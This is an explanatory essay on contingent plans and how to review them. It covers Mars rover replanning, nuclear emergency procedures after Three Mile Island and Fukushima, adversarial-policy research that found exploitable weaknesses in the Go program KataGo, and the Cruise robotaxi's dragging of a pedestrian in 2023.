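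These checks leave many branches unexamined, which is acceptable mainly because most failures on Mars have minor consequences. If an activity no longer fits, the planner drops it. If one runs past its cutoff time, the rover stops it and runs a cleanup sequence. The rover can then sleep, recharge and wait for a new plan. For more serious faults, it has a safe mode in which the ground team takes back direct control. If the rover meets a branch that the plan doesn't list, it will often lose some science or a sol of work but remain unharmed.

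The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. The third branch point added only 0.3 points because a failed photograph did no harm beyond the lost opportunity. Suppose that attempting one with a nearly empty battery caused damage equivalent to losing 1,000 points. The two-branch plan in the table would then be worth 74.6 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 44.6 points. If the planner's model included the danger, a plan with two branch points could still achieve an expected 72.5 points by replacing the photograph with a weather reading. If nobody had thought of the danger, the plan would keep the photograph, with its expected loss of 30 points.

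A reviewer who relies on replanning should therefore check that the rover can reach a safe waiting state from any situation the plan might lead to and stay there until help arrives. Even Perseverance cannot always sleep safely. Waldram explains that switching the heater on its sample-handling arm on or off puts extra load on the arm, which can trigger fault protection or damage the hardware. So during some arm work, the team has to keep the rover awake when the planner would normally let it sleep. Waiting can also become dangerous over time. The solar-powered rover Opportunity lost contact with Earth in a dust storm in 2018 and never recovered.

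Some machines have no safe waiting state. A spacecraft descending to Mars cannot pause while engineers on Earth consider a problem, an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in the road may put people in more danger. Their designers have to prepare a safe response to an emergency before it happens, or provide a planner that can find one in time.

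## Nuclear plant emergency procedures after Three Mile Island

A nuclear reactor cannot stop and wait for help as a rover can. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 1% a few hours later. For a reactor with a thermal output of 2,700 megawatts, that is roughly 160 megawatts at first and 27 later, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. Operators therefore need a plan for the hours after any shutdown. Their emergency operating procedures are contingent plans that people write, check and carry out.

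Before 1979, emergency procedures were mostly event-based, meaning that each dealt with a particular accident, such as a broken pipe or a leaking steam generator tube. The crew first worked out which accident was happening and then followed the procedure for it. This works well when the diagnosis is right, because the steps suit the cause. A wrong diagnosis puts the crew on the wrong branch, and an accident that combines several faults may have no branch.

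### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Without that water, the steam generators drew less heat out of the reactor's coolant, so the coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. As intended, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and the reactor shut down. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

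Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the steam generators boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds. Two minutes into the accident, the reactor's pressure dropped sharply, and two emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

The operators watched the water level rise in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds water under a cushion of steam, and took this as a sign that the system had plenty of water. They had also learned in training not to let the tank fill, because without the steam cushion they would have trouble controlling the pressure. Within minutes they shut down one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction.

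In fact the system was losing water. The open valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so water rose into the pressurizer on its way out, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed more water after it. The operators expected a leak to make pressure and water level fall together. Coolant escaped through the valve for about two hours and 20 minutes, until someone closed a second valve behind it. About half the core melted.

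A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported on the accident later that year. It concluded that the accident would have remained minor if the valve had closed, if the operators had realised that it was open, or if they had left the injection pumps running. It found the relevant procedures confusing. It also found that the training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, so crews could not have practised this branch on it.

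In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had cut back the injection too. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, so their procedures didn't include this branch.

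### Replacing causes with conditions

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to rewrite their procedures. The NRC's *Task HF4* describes the aim as letting operators control an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. Such procedures are called symptom-based or function-based. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues write in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State* that all western countries with large nuclear programmes came to recognise their benefits.

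Listing every possible cause of an emergency is impractical because equipment failures can combine in too many ways. If a plant has 30 pieces of equipment that matter in an emergency, each of which may work or fail, it has 30 possible single failures, 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three, and more than a billion combinations in all, even ignoring the order of failure. Impink, Rumancik and Easter (1985) make a similar point about instrument readings in *Method and apparatus for on-line monitoring*, a patent for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. The possible combinations of readings are too numerous to list, and a list of only the probable ones leaves out the unlikely combinations that several simultaneous failures can produce.

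Westinghouse's procedures instead have operators watch a few critical safety functions, the things a plant must keep doing to hold its radioactive material in. The company's *Design Process of the Farley Status Tree Monitoring System Displays*, written for a plant in Alabama, lists six in order of priority, starting with those that protect the barriers closest to the fuel.

| Priority | Safety function | What the operators need to maintain |
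|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | the chain reaction stays off |
| 2 | Core cooling | coolant carries heat away from the fuel |
| 3 | Heat sink | the coolant can pass its heat on |
| 4 | Integrity | the reactor vessel and its piping stay intact |
| 5 | Containment | the building around the reactor holds |
| 6 | Inventory | the system contains the right amount of coolant |

For each function, the operators work through a short decision tree of questions about instrument readings, with the most serious conditions first. Each path ends in one of four grades: satisfied, not satisfied, severe challenge or jeopardy. Every ending other than satisfied points to a procedure for restoring the function.

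Operators deal first with the function that has the worst grade, and use the order of the functions only to break ties. If containment is in jeopardy while core cooling faces only a severe challenge, they deal with containment first. If both are in jeopardy, they start with core cooling. Once they confirm a reading of jeopardy or severe challenge, they must leave whatever event-based procedure they are following. If the worst grade is "not satisfied", they may use their judgement.

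Six functions with four grades each can combine in 4,096 ways. The priority rule reduces these to at most 19 cases: 18 in which one of the six functions comes first with one of the three unsatisfactory grades, and one in which all six are satisfied. The billion combinations of failures can still occur, but the operators don't have to tell them apart to know what to do next. The safe regions used for ACAS X similarly group many encounters by whether a given response will work.

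At Three Mile Island, the crew could have judged core cooling by comparing the coolant's temperature with its boiling point. Water boils at about 342 °C under 15 megapascals, roughly a reactor's normal pressure, but at about 286 °C under 7 megapascals, so coolant at 300 °C would start to boil if the pressure fell from 15 to 7 megapascals. A crew that finds the coolant boiling knows it should keep injecting water, even if it doesn't know where the leak is.

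### Why the event-based procedures stayed

Plants still relied partly on diagnosis. In a letter to the NRC, the Westinghouse Owners Group (1981), an association of utilities with Westinghouse reactors, proposed two sets of guidelines for use together. If the crew recognises the accident, it follows an event-based guideline while checking the safety functions. If it cannot identify the accident, or finds a function failing, it switches to a restoration guideline. Once the functions are safe, the crew tries again to diagnose the accident.

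The Owners Group had examined 115 sequences of failures following pipe breaks and similar accidents. It decided that 73 were likely enough to need event-based guidance and set aside the other 42 because their estimated probability fell below a cut-off of one in 100 million. The restoration guidelines were to cover those 42 and anything the analysis had missed. There were to be only 14 of these guidelines, for an early list of five safety functions.

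This catch-all branch does more than stop and ask for help. But the Owners Group acknowledged that restoring the functions keeps the plant safe and may not end the emergency, because a full recovery depends on knowing what has broken. If a steam generator tube is leaking, for example, pumping in more water replaces the loss, but the crew still has to find the leaking generator and isolate it.

Different accidents can also produce the same readings. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report Wood-Leaver and Associates prepared for the NRC, warns that operators who attend to only a few functions may then reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond ineffectively. In the report's method, reviewers go back to accident sequences, so they still have to think about causes even if operators often don't. For each sequence, they draw a tree of what the operators might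 do and check that the guidance leads them to an effective response.

### How people check the procedures

NRC staff reviewed the Westinghouse guidelines before plants adopted them. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation of "Emergency Response Guidelines"* (1983), the staff asked for each step whether it would have the expected result and whether the guidelines offered enough alternatives if equipment failed. They also asked whether the instructions as a whole would bring the plant to a safe shutdown. The guidelines were generic and addressed to procedure writers, so each plant then had to produce its own version for its control room.

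The industry checks these plant-specific procedures through verification and validation. Verification confirms that a procedure is technically correct, follows the generic guidelines and matches the plant, down to the labels on the switches. Validation confirms that operators can use it to manage an emergency. To validate a procedure, crews run simulated accidents, walk through the steps in the control room and the plant, or discuss them around a table.

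Each simulator run follows only one branch. If each run took an hour, a crew could run the 73 sequences in about two working weeks, but the 4,525 combinations of up to three failures in the example above would take more than two years. A run also tests the procedure only against the simulator's model of the plant, the weakness the Kemeny commission found in the training simulator.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (1987) reports that eight of the first ten plant operators evaluated had not adequately verified and validated their procedures, trained their staff to use them, or documented departures from the generic guidelines. At Rancho Seco in California, a control system lost power in December 1985 and the reactor cooled too quickly. The generic guidelines included a procedure for that failure, but the plant's own procedures did not. A reviewer who checked only the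 generic guidelines would have missed the omission.

In 1988 the NRC shifted the focus of its inspections from whether plants complied with programme commitments to whether their procedures were accurate and usable, and inspected 28 plants. At Crystal River in Florida, the NRC (1988) found numerous technical and human-factors deficiencies but still judged the procedures adequate for continued operation. In inspections from October 1988 to September 1991, the NRC (1992) still found procedures that called for instruments the plant lacked, equipment nobody could reach, and actions that accident conditions would make impossible. Other procedures had incorrect steps or misleading logic.

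Reading the text alone does not reveal most of these faults. The instruction "Open the valve by hand" can look correct on paper when the valve is out of reach. Even a walk-through can miss a problem if it takes place in a cool, well-lit building that would be full of steam during the accident. The reviewer has to check each step against the conditions operators would face on that branch of the plan.

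Checking the official documents is not enough if operators also use others. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Special Inspections* describes operators at a boiling-water reactor who shut it down because they were following a one-page "hard card" in the control room, which listed a water temperature for shutdown. Nobody had put the card through the required review, and it contradicted procedures that had passed review.

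### Operators and procedures that do not fit

Davis-Besse had another accident in 1985, when it lost the water supply to its steam generators. Its new procedures told the operators when to begin "feed and bleed" cooling, in which they inject water into the reactor and let hot coolant out through a relief valve. The plant reached that point, but the operators did not begin at once. According to the NRC, they delayed because the available instruments did not clearly show that the plant had reached that point, and because they believed they had time to restore the normal water supply first. They restored it and the core survived, but the NRC questioned whether they would otherwise have started feed and bleed in time.

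Following the procedure more strictly would have been better in that case, but not in every case. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, watched professional crews at two plants in 38 runs of difficult simulator scenarios. Some involved a leak from the reactor into a connected low-pressure system, and others a loss of the heat sink. In some cases, the procedures did not fully address the problem, and the crews handled it by forming their own picture of what was happening and planning from it.

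Validating an emergency procedure in a simulator is complicated because a successful run is evidence about the procedure and the crew together. An experienced crew may fill a gap in the procedure without anyone noticing, but a less experienced crew, or a computer that carries out the steps literally, might fail on the same branch.

Computers took over part of the monitoring early on. The Farley system evaluates the decision trees continuously and alerts the operators when a safety function deteriorates, so they don't have to work through the trees on paper. But operators who read the meters themselves could also judge from a needle's behaviour whether to trust the reading, so Westinghouse had the displays show the path through each tree and the sensor readings behind it. Operators are supposed to check these before acting on an alarm, but the check only helps if the sensors are working.

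### Fukushima and the loss of the instruments

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators, along with switchgear and batteries. The control room for Units 1 and 2 went dark, and the operators lost the readings they needed to judge the state of the reactors. They brought in car batteries to power some of the gauges. That evening one of these gauges showed the water in Unit 1 about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. According to later analyses, the water had by then fallen well below the top of the fuel. The gauge read too high because it compared the reactor's water with a separate column of water, some of which had boiled away.

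A symptom-based procedure cannot correct for such an error. Operators can follow it without knowing the cause, but they depend more heavily on the readings. At Unit 1, a single false reading made a failing safety function look sound. The operators also lacked the power and pumps to carry out many of the actions a procedure might have called for, and three reactor cores melted.

US plants had separate guidelines for accidents that damage the core. After Fukushima, the NRC inspected these guidelines at all 104 operating US reactors and found that many plants still had to train their staff or update the documents (ENEWSPF, 2011). The owners of boiling-water reactors later revised both their emergency procedures and their severe accident guidance. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the revision included lessons from Fukushima.

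In 2012, the NRC also ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and the industry did so through a programme called FLEX. A plant first relies on its installed equipment and batteries, switching off whatever it can spare to make the batteries last. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators, stored where floods and earthquakes should not destroy them. Finally, more equipment arrives from national centres in Memphis and Phoenix. The instructions include ways to take essential readings with portable meters if the control room loses its instruments.

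FLEX extends the idea of planning for conditions instead of causes. Its planners assumed that the plant had lost all alternating current and normal access to its cooling water, for whatever reason, and asked how staff could keep the fuel cool. They also assumed that well-protected batteries would survive, which makes this baseline milder than what happened at Fukushima. If the batteries fail, the crew has to start with portable meters and pumps while the fuel is already heating up.

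## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that fails on unusual positions

Unlike the operators at Fukushima, who had to act on a gauge that read too high, a program that plays the board game Go receives the exact position of every stone, and the rules define every legal move. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, is far stronger than any human in ordinary games, but it loses almost every time to certain opponents that amateurs can beat.

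In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

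Wu explains the design in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a position, predicts the best next moves, and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search program plays out the promising moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and continues from there. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. The network plays better with search than alone, so KataGo plays many games against itself with search and then trains the network to predict the results. The better network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

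KataGo's network learns from positions that arise when two strong copies of it play each other. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, but the current training run has produced 5.4 billion rows of training data from about 106 million games, according to the project's training site. The network has to generalise from these to every other position. Positions that neither copy has a reason to create hardly appear in the data.

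### Training an opponent against a fixed program

Researchers computed an exact best response in limit hold'em, but nobody can compute one to KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to look for one. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. In ordinary self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network, but the adversary's search predicted them with KataGo's network. The attacker therefore needs a copy of KataGo that can be run on any position, but doesn't need access to the network's weights.

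An untrained adversary loses nearly every game to a strong opponent, so it has difficulty learning anything. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against an early version of KataGo first, moved on to later versions as it started winning, and then let KataGo search more.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the way games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it, even doomed ones. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed before removing them. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. Training this adversary took 20 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still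 change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program, this time using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The new adversary found a different weakness. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. Those stones now form a ring, and KataGo's network wrongly rates the ring as safe until the adversary captures it. The attack also works without the patch:

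| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Although the attack's win rate at ten million visits is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, more search clearly reduces the problem without solving it. One likely reason is that the search uses the same network to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

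People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

In ordinary play, the human needs the head start. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, but most observers had still expected Shin to lose. The versions and settings differ, so the two results aren't exactly comparable.

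### Why average strength gave no warning

The number of games KataGo loses because of rings depends on how often a ring decides the game and how often KataGo misjudges it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rings decide one ordinary game in 10,000 and that KataGo loses 97% of those. KataGo then loses about one game in 10,000 this way, too few to notice. An opponent who can create a ring in every game would win 97% of the time, even though KataGo plays the same way as before.

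Rings seem to have been very rare in training. According to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's predictions for many ring positions changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games started from such positions. Rings must have been much rarer than that in ordinary self-play. Wu suggests that the network relies on shortcuts that work for ordinary groups. For example, an eye is usually false, and so gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule can fail for a group that loops back on itself. The exception also confuses human players, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

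Self-play as used in practice is not guaranteed to produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Certain idealised forms of self-play do converge on such a strategy, and it was reasonable to expect self-play to at least find and remove the easy exploits. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary. A rating cannot represent this cycle because it puts all players in a single order.

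KataGo's published ratings also come only from games between KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness they all share. Games against unrelated programs might not have revealed it either. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but surprisingly high for a player that loses to amateurs.

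### Three attempted repairs

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

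In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. They wanted a program that would not make losing mistakes a human would avoid, and that an attacker could not beat reliably without a lot of computation.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
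| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | ring |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | gift of two stones |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | larger, oblong ring |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | ring around a very small group |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | long ring |
| vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | ring on a crowded board |

The first three rows concern KataGo's own approach, which is to train on known ring positions. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid recreating an earlier position. That rule matters in very few positions, so training did little to teach the network when it matters. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, and search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training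 data in February 2024, but the May network still lost to a ring of a new shape.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, each version learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the defence, still won 42% of its games against the final version. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% of the defence's computation and won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits of search. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence had at least made attacks harder.

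The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top humans but still lost to attacks that used rings. They now suspect self-play is the cause, since training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions.

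Humans find all the rings in these attacks about equally easy to handle. The networks learned to handle particular kinds of ring, and a variation was enough to beat them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Defending against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore make a program robust, but nobody knows how large the collection would have to be.

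### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original adversary's games, ResTNet lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The network judges rings better, but these games were fixed in advance. Earlier KataGo versions had also learned to resist the original adversary before new adversaries beat them.

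KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. Its July 2026 release was the first to support them, and self-play began switching to them in late August. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Nobody appears to have published results from training a new adversary against them, so how well they resist attack is unknown. The experience with the earlier vision transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design is enough to protect them.

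Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, thanks to examples that people added by hand. But Wu regards the research problem as unsolved, because capturing races can involve several groups, eyes of different sizes and many other complications, and the network will still fail on some rare combination with a large enough ring.

### What a failed search for weaknesses shows

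Each game the adversary wins is a counterexample, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the program is robust. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. A reviewer who stopped at any of those rounds might have approved the program. But the ninth adversary beat all of those versions, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries did badly because they had got stuck in training, not because their opponents were more robust.

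A search can therefore refute a policy but not certify it. Certification would need a proof like those for the ACAS X networks, and nobody has one for full-size Go. The results of a search also apply only to the version tested. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against KataGo's newest network did poorly against a much earlier one, and vice versa. Retraining can remove one weakness and introduce another, so a reviewer has to repeat the search after each update.

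*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which a group of trained agents does badly. It doesn't have to train an opponent, so it is much faster than the method that beat KataGo, which makes searching for such failures more practical. It also works with any type of agent.

### Bad moves and lost positions

A player can lose a game without making a mistake, because some positions are lost whatever the player does. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) therefore count a situation as a bug only if another policy would do better from there. They write V^π(s) for the result of following policy π from situation *s*, and V*(s) for the best result any policy could achieve from *s*. The situation is a bug if the two differ. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a bug is a situation where V^π(s) is 0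 and V*(s) is 1.

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a car to illustrate the difference between a bug and an unavoidable failure. A crash is a bug if the car accelerates towards a wall, but not if an object hits the car and no driver could have avoided it.

KataGo's losses to the adversary are bugs in this sense. The adversary is a fixed program, so we can treat it as part of the environment, and amateurs have beaten it, which shows that another policy can succeed. Without the amateurs' wins, KataGo's losses might only have meant that the adversary was a better Go player. A reviewer cannot tell whether a loss is a bug by looking for odd moves, because surprising moves can be good. On a 7×7 board, KataGo has found some that appear to improve on lines people had studied since the 1990s.

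This definition of a bug covers everything that follows from a situation, so it doesn't identify the bad decision. In Jain and colleagues' example, the car may have turned a corner 27 steps before it accelerated towards the wall. That earlier situation is also a bug, even if the turn was sensible, because the policy leads from there to the crash. Jain and colleagues define a fault as a decision that takes the agent from a situation where some policy could guarantee safety to one where none can. To find the fault, they work backwards through the failed run and test whether any policy could still have guaranteed safety from each situation.

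According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, KataGo still confidently predicts a win many moves after the game is irreversibly lost. Its estimate of its chances collapses just before the capture. A reviewer who starts at the collapse will search for a saving move when none exists, because the decisive mistake came much earlier. The same problem arises in reviewing an ACAS X encounter that has reached a point where no advisory is safe.

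Confirming that a policy has a bug can be hard. Suppose a delivery policy takes 12 hours. Finding a nine-hour route would prove that the policy wastes at least three hours, but calculating that no route can take less than seven hours would not prove a bug, because the best route might still take 12. Steinmetz and colleagues show that this holds in general: estimates of how good a solution might be cannot confirm a bug, so the reviewer has to find a solution that does better. That can be as hard as the original planning problem, and people often train a policy because planning is too hard.

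Safety can be easier to test than efficiency, because the reviewer only needs to find some way of avoiding the accident, however slow. Jain and colleagues' programs often found one quickly, even when they could change only one of the policy's decisions in any run. If one change removes a bug, it also suggests a repair. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) similarly runs an ordinary search planner on a task to find out whether it was solvable. This requires knowledge of what each action does, but not of how the agent makes decisions.

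*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022) and *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* propose another approach, which compares how the same policy performs on related tasks. Suppose a robot crosses a room with five obstacles, but crashes when the tester removes one and runs it again. The crash is a bug, because the robot's first route would still have worked. The tester can tell this without knowing the best route, because removing the obstacle made the task no harder.

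### Environments that do not look for weaknesses

In most environments, nobody trains an adversary to make a policy fail, so an engineer might reasonably ask why anyone should care about failures that only a determined opponent would find. KataGo's history gives this objection some support. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their adversaries did, so someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games has little reason to worry about rings.

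In such an environment, the reviewer needs to know how often the policy will fail, which adversarial search does not measure. Jain and colleagues' definition of safety ignores probability, so a policy counts as unsafe if even one very unlikely series of outcomes leads to an accident.

But random tests, like the ten simulated sols for a Mars rover, are also poor at measuring rare failures. A policy that fails once in a million runs will probably pass 100,000 random tests but fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Jain and colleagues' search favours outcomes that bring the agent closer to an accident, and finds many more unsafe runs than uniform random sampling. Once engineers know what a failure looks like, they can estimate how often its conditions occur and decide whether to fix it.

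Such an estimate can go out of date when people are part of the environment. After the ring attack became public, players other than the researchers used it to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Rings had been rare because hardly anyone had a reason to make them, but now anyone who wanted to beat one of these programs had a reason.

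## Two robotaxi failures: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

City streets produce situations that a robotaxi handles badly, without anyone having to train an adversary to find them. A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. When the software can't carry on normally, it can stop the car, pull over to the edge of the road, or request help from a person in a remote centre. These fallback actions made matters worse twice in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. In December 2025, many cars belonging to Waymo, which began as a Google project, failed to move when they should have.

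### The Cruise collision

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Cruise accident from an investigation the company commissioned. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started to cross the road on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

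| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | the pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | she leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | she lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | the robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | the robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
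| 1.78 | the robotaxi stops, with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | it begins to pull over | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | it stops again, having dragged her 20 feet | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian, and about five seconds before the robotaxi's impact, those paths would have led to a collision between the two. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

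Cruise (2024) published the investigation with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Once the pedestrian was in the air, the car could have avoided her only by braking the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. However, an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on. The dragging was therefore a bug in the sense used for KataGo's losses, because a policy of staying put would have done better from the same situation.

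### A sensible action on the wrong branch

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. If it had detected a frontal collision with the pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop. Instead, it recorded a side collision, which it rated as less severe, so the car tried to pull over in the outermost lane.

The software located the impact using the position where its sensors had last tracked the pedestrian. She was so close to the front of the car that it hid most of her from the lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still in view, so the software placed her at the side of the car. Exponent calls this mistake the root cause of the dragging. A map error also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but the map had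 the edge of that lane wrong, so the software searched for another place to stop.

Pulling over usually reduces risk, since a car stopped in traffic may cause another collision or block an ambulance. The manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is under the car, which is almost always true after a side collision. The plan contained a suitable response to what had happened, but the software took the wrong listed branch, so a catch-all for unrecognised events would not have helped. The widget robot has the same problem with a flaw that leaves no blemish.

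Engineers call the intended result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the option with the least risk. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should have waited for a person's guidance before moving. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already begun to pull over, about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made the pull-over immediate because people had complained for months about its cars blocking traffic.

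The car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because her body made a wheel slip. The software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car and triggered a fallback action meant for faulty equipment, which happened to limit the harm.

### The "insane hypothetical"

The day after the accident, officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) questioned Cruise about it. Luu's notes on the investigation quote a later chat between a company lawyer and a government affairs executive. The lawyer thought it unrealistic to expect a car to predict another vehicle's hit-and-run and brake for it. The executive complained that the officials "tend to ask insane hypotheticals", and the lawyer agreed. They were discussing whether the car should have anticipated the first collision, rather than its movement after the second.

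Koopman replies that it is "quite foreseeable" for a vehicle to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. The reply is persuasive because a plan can cover such a case without predicting the details. A car that slows down whenever a collision looks likely in the next lane gains time, whether the pedestrian then runs back, falls over or lands in front of it. If a car that has hit someone stays still until it is clear where that person is, it doesn't need separate instructions for each way the accident could have happened. Nuclear emergency procedures gained the same advantage when they began to base actions on the plant's condition instead of the accident's cause.

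Such caution has drawbacks. Koopman acknowledges that a car that reacts quickly to real obstacles is also more likely to brake hard for false alarms, which is called "phantom braking". Cars that wait for a person after every minor collision will also block more traffic.

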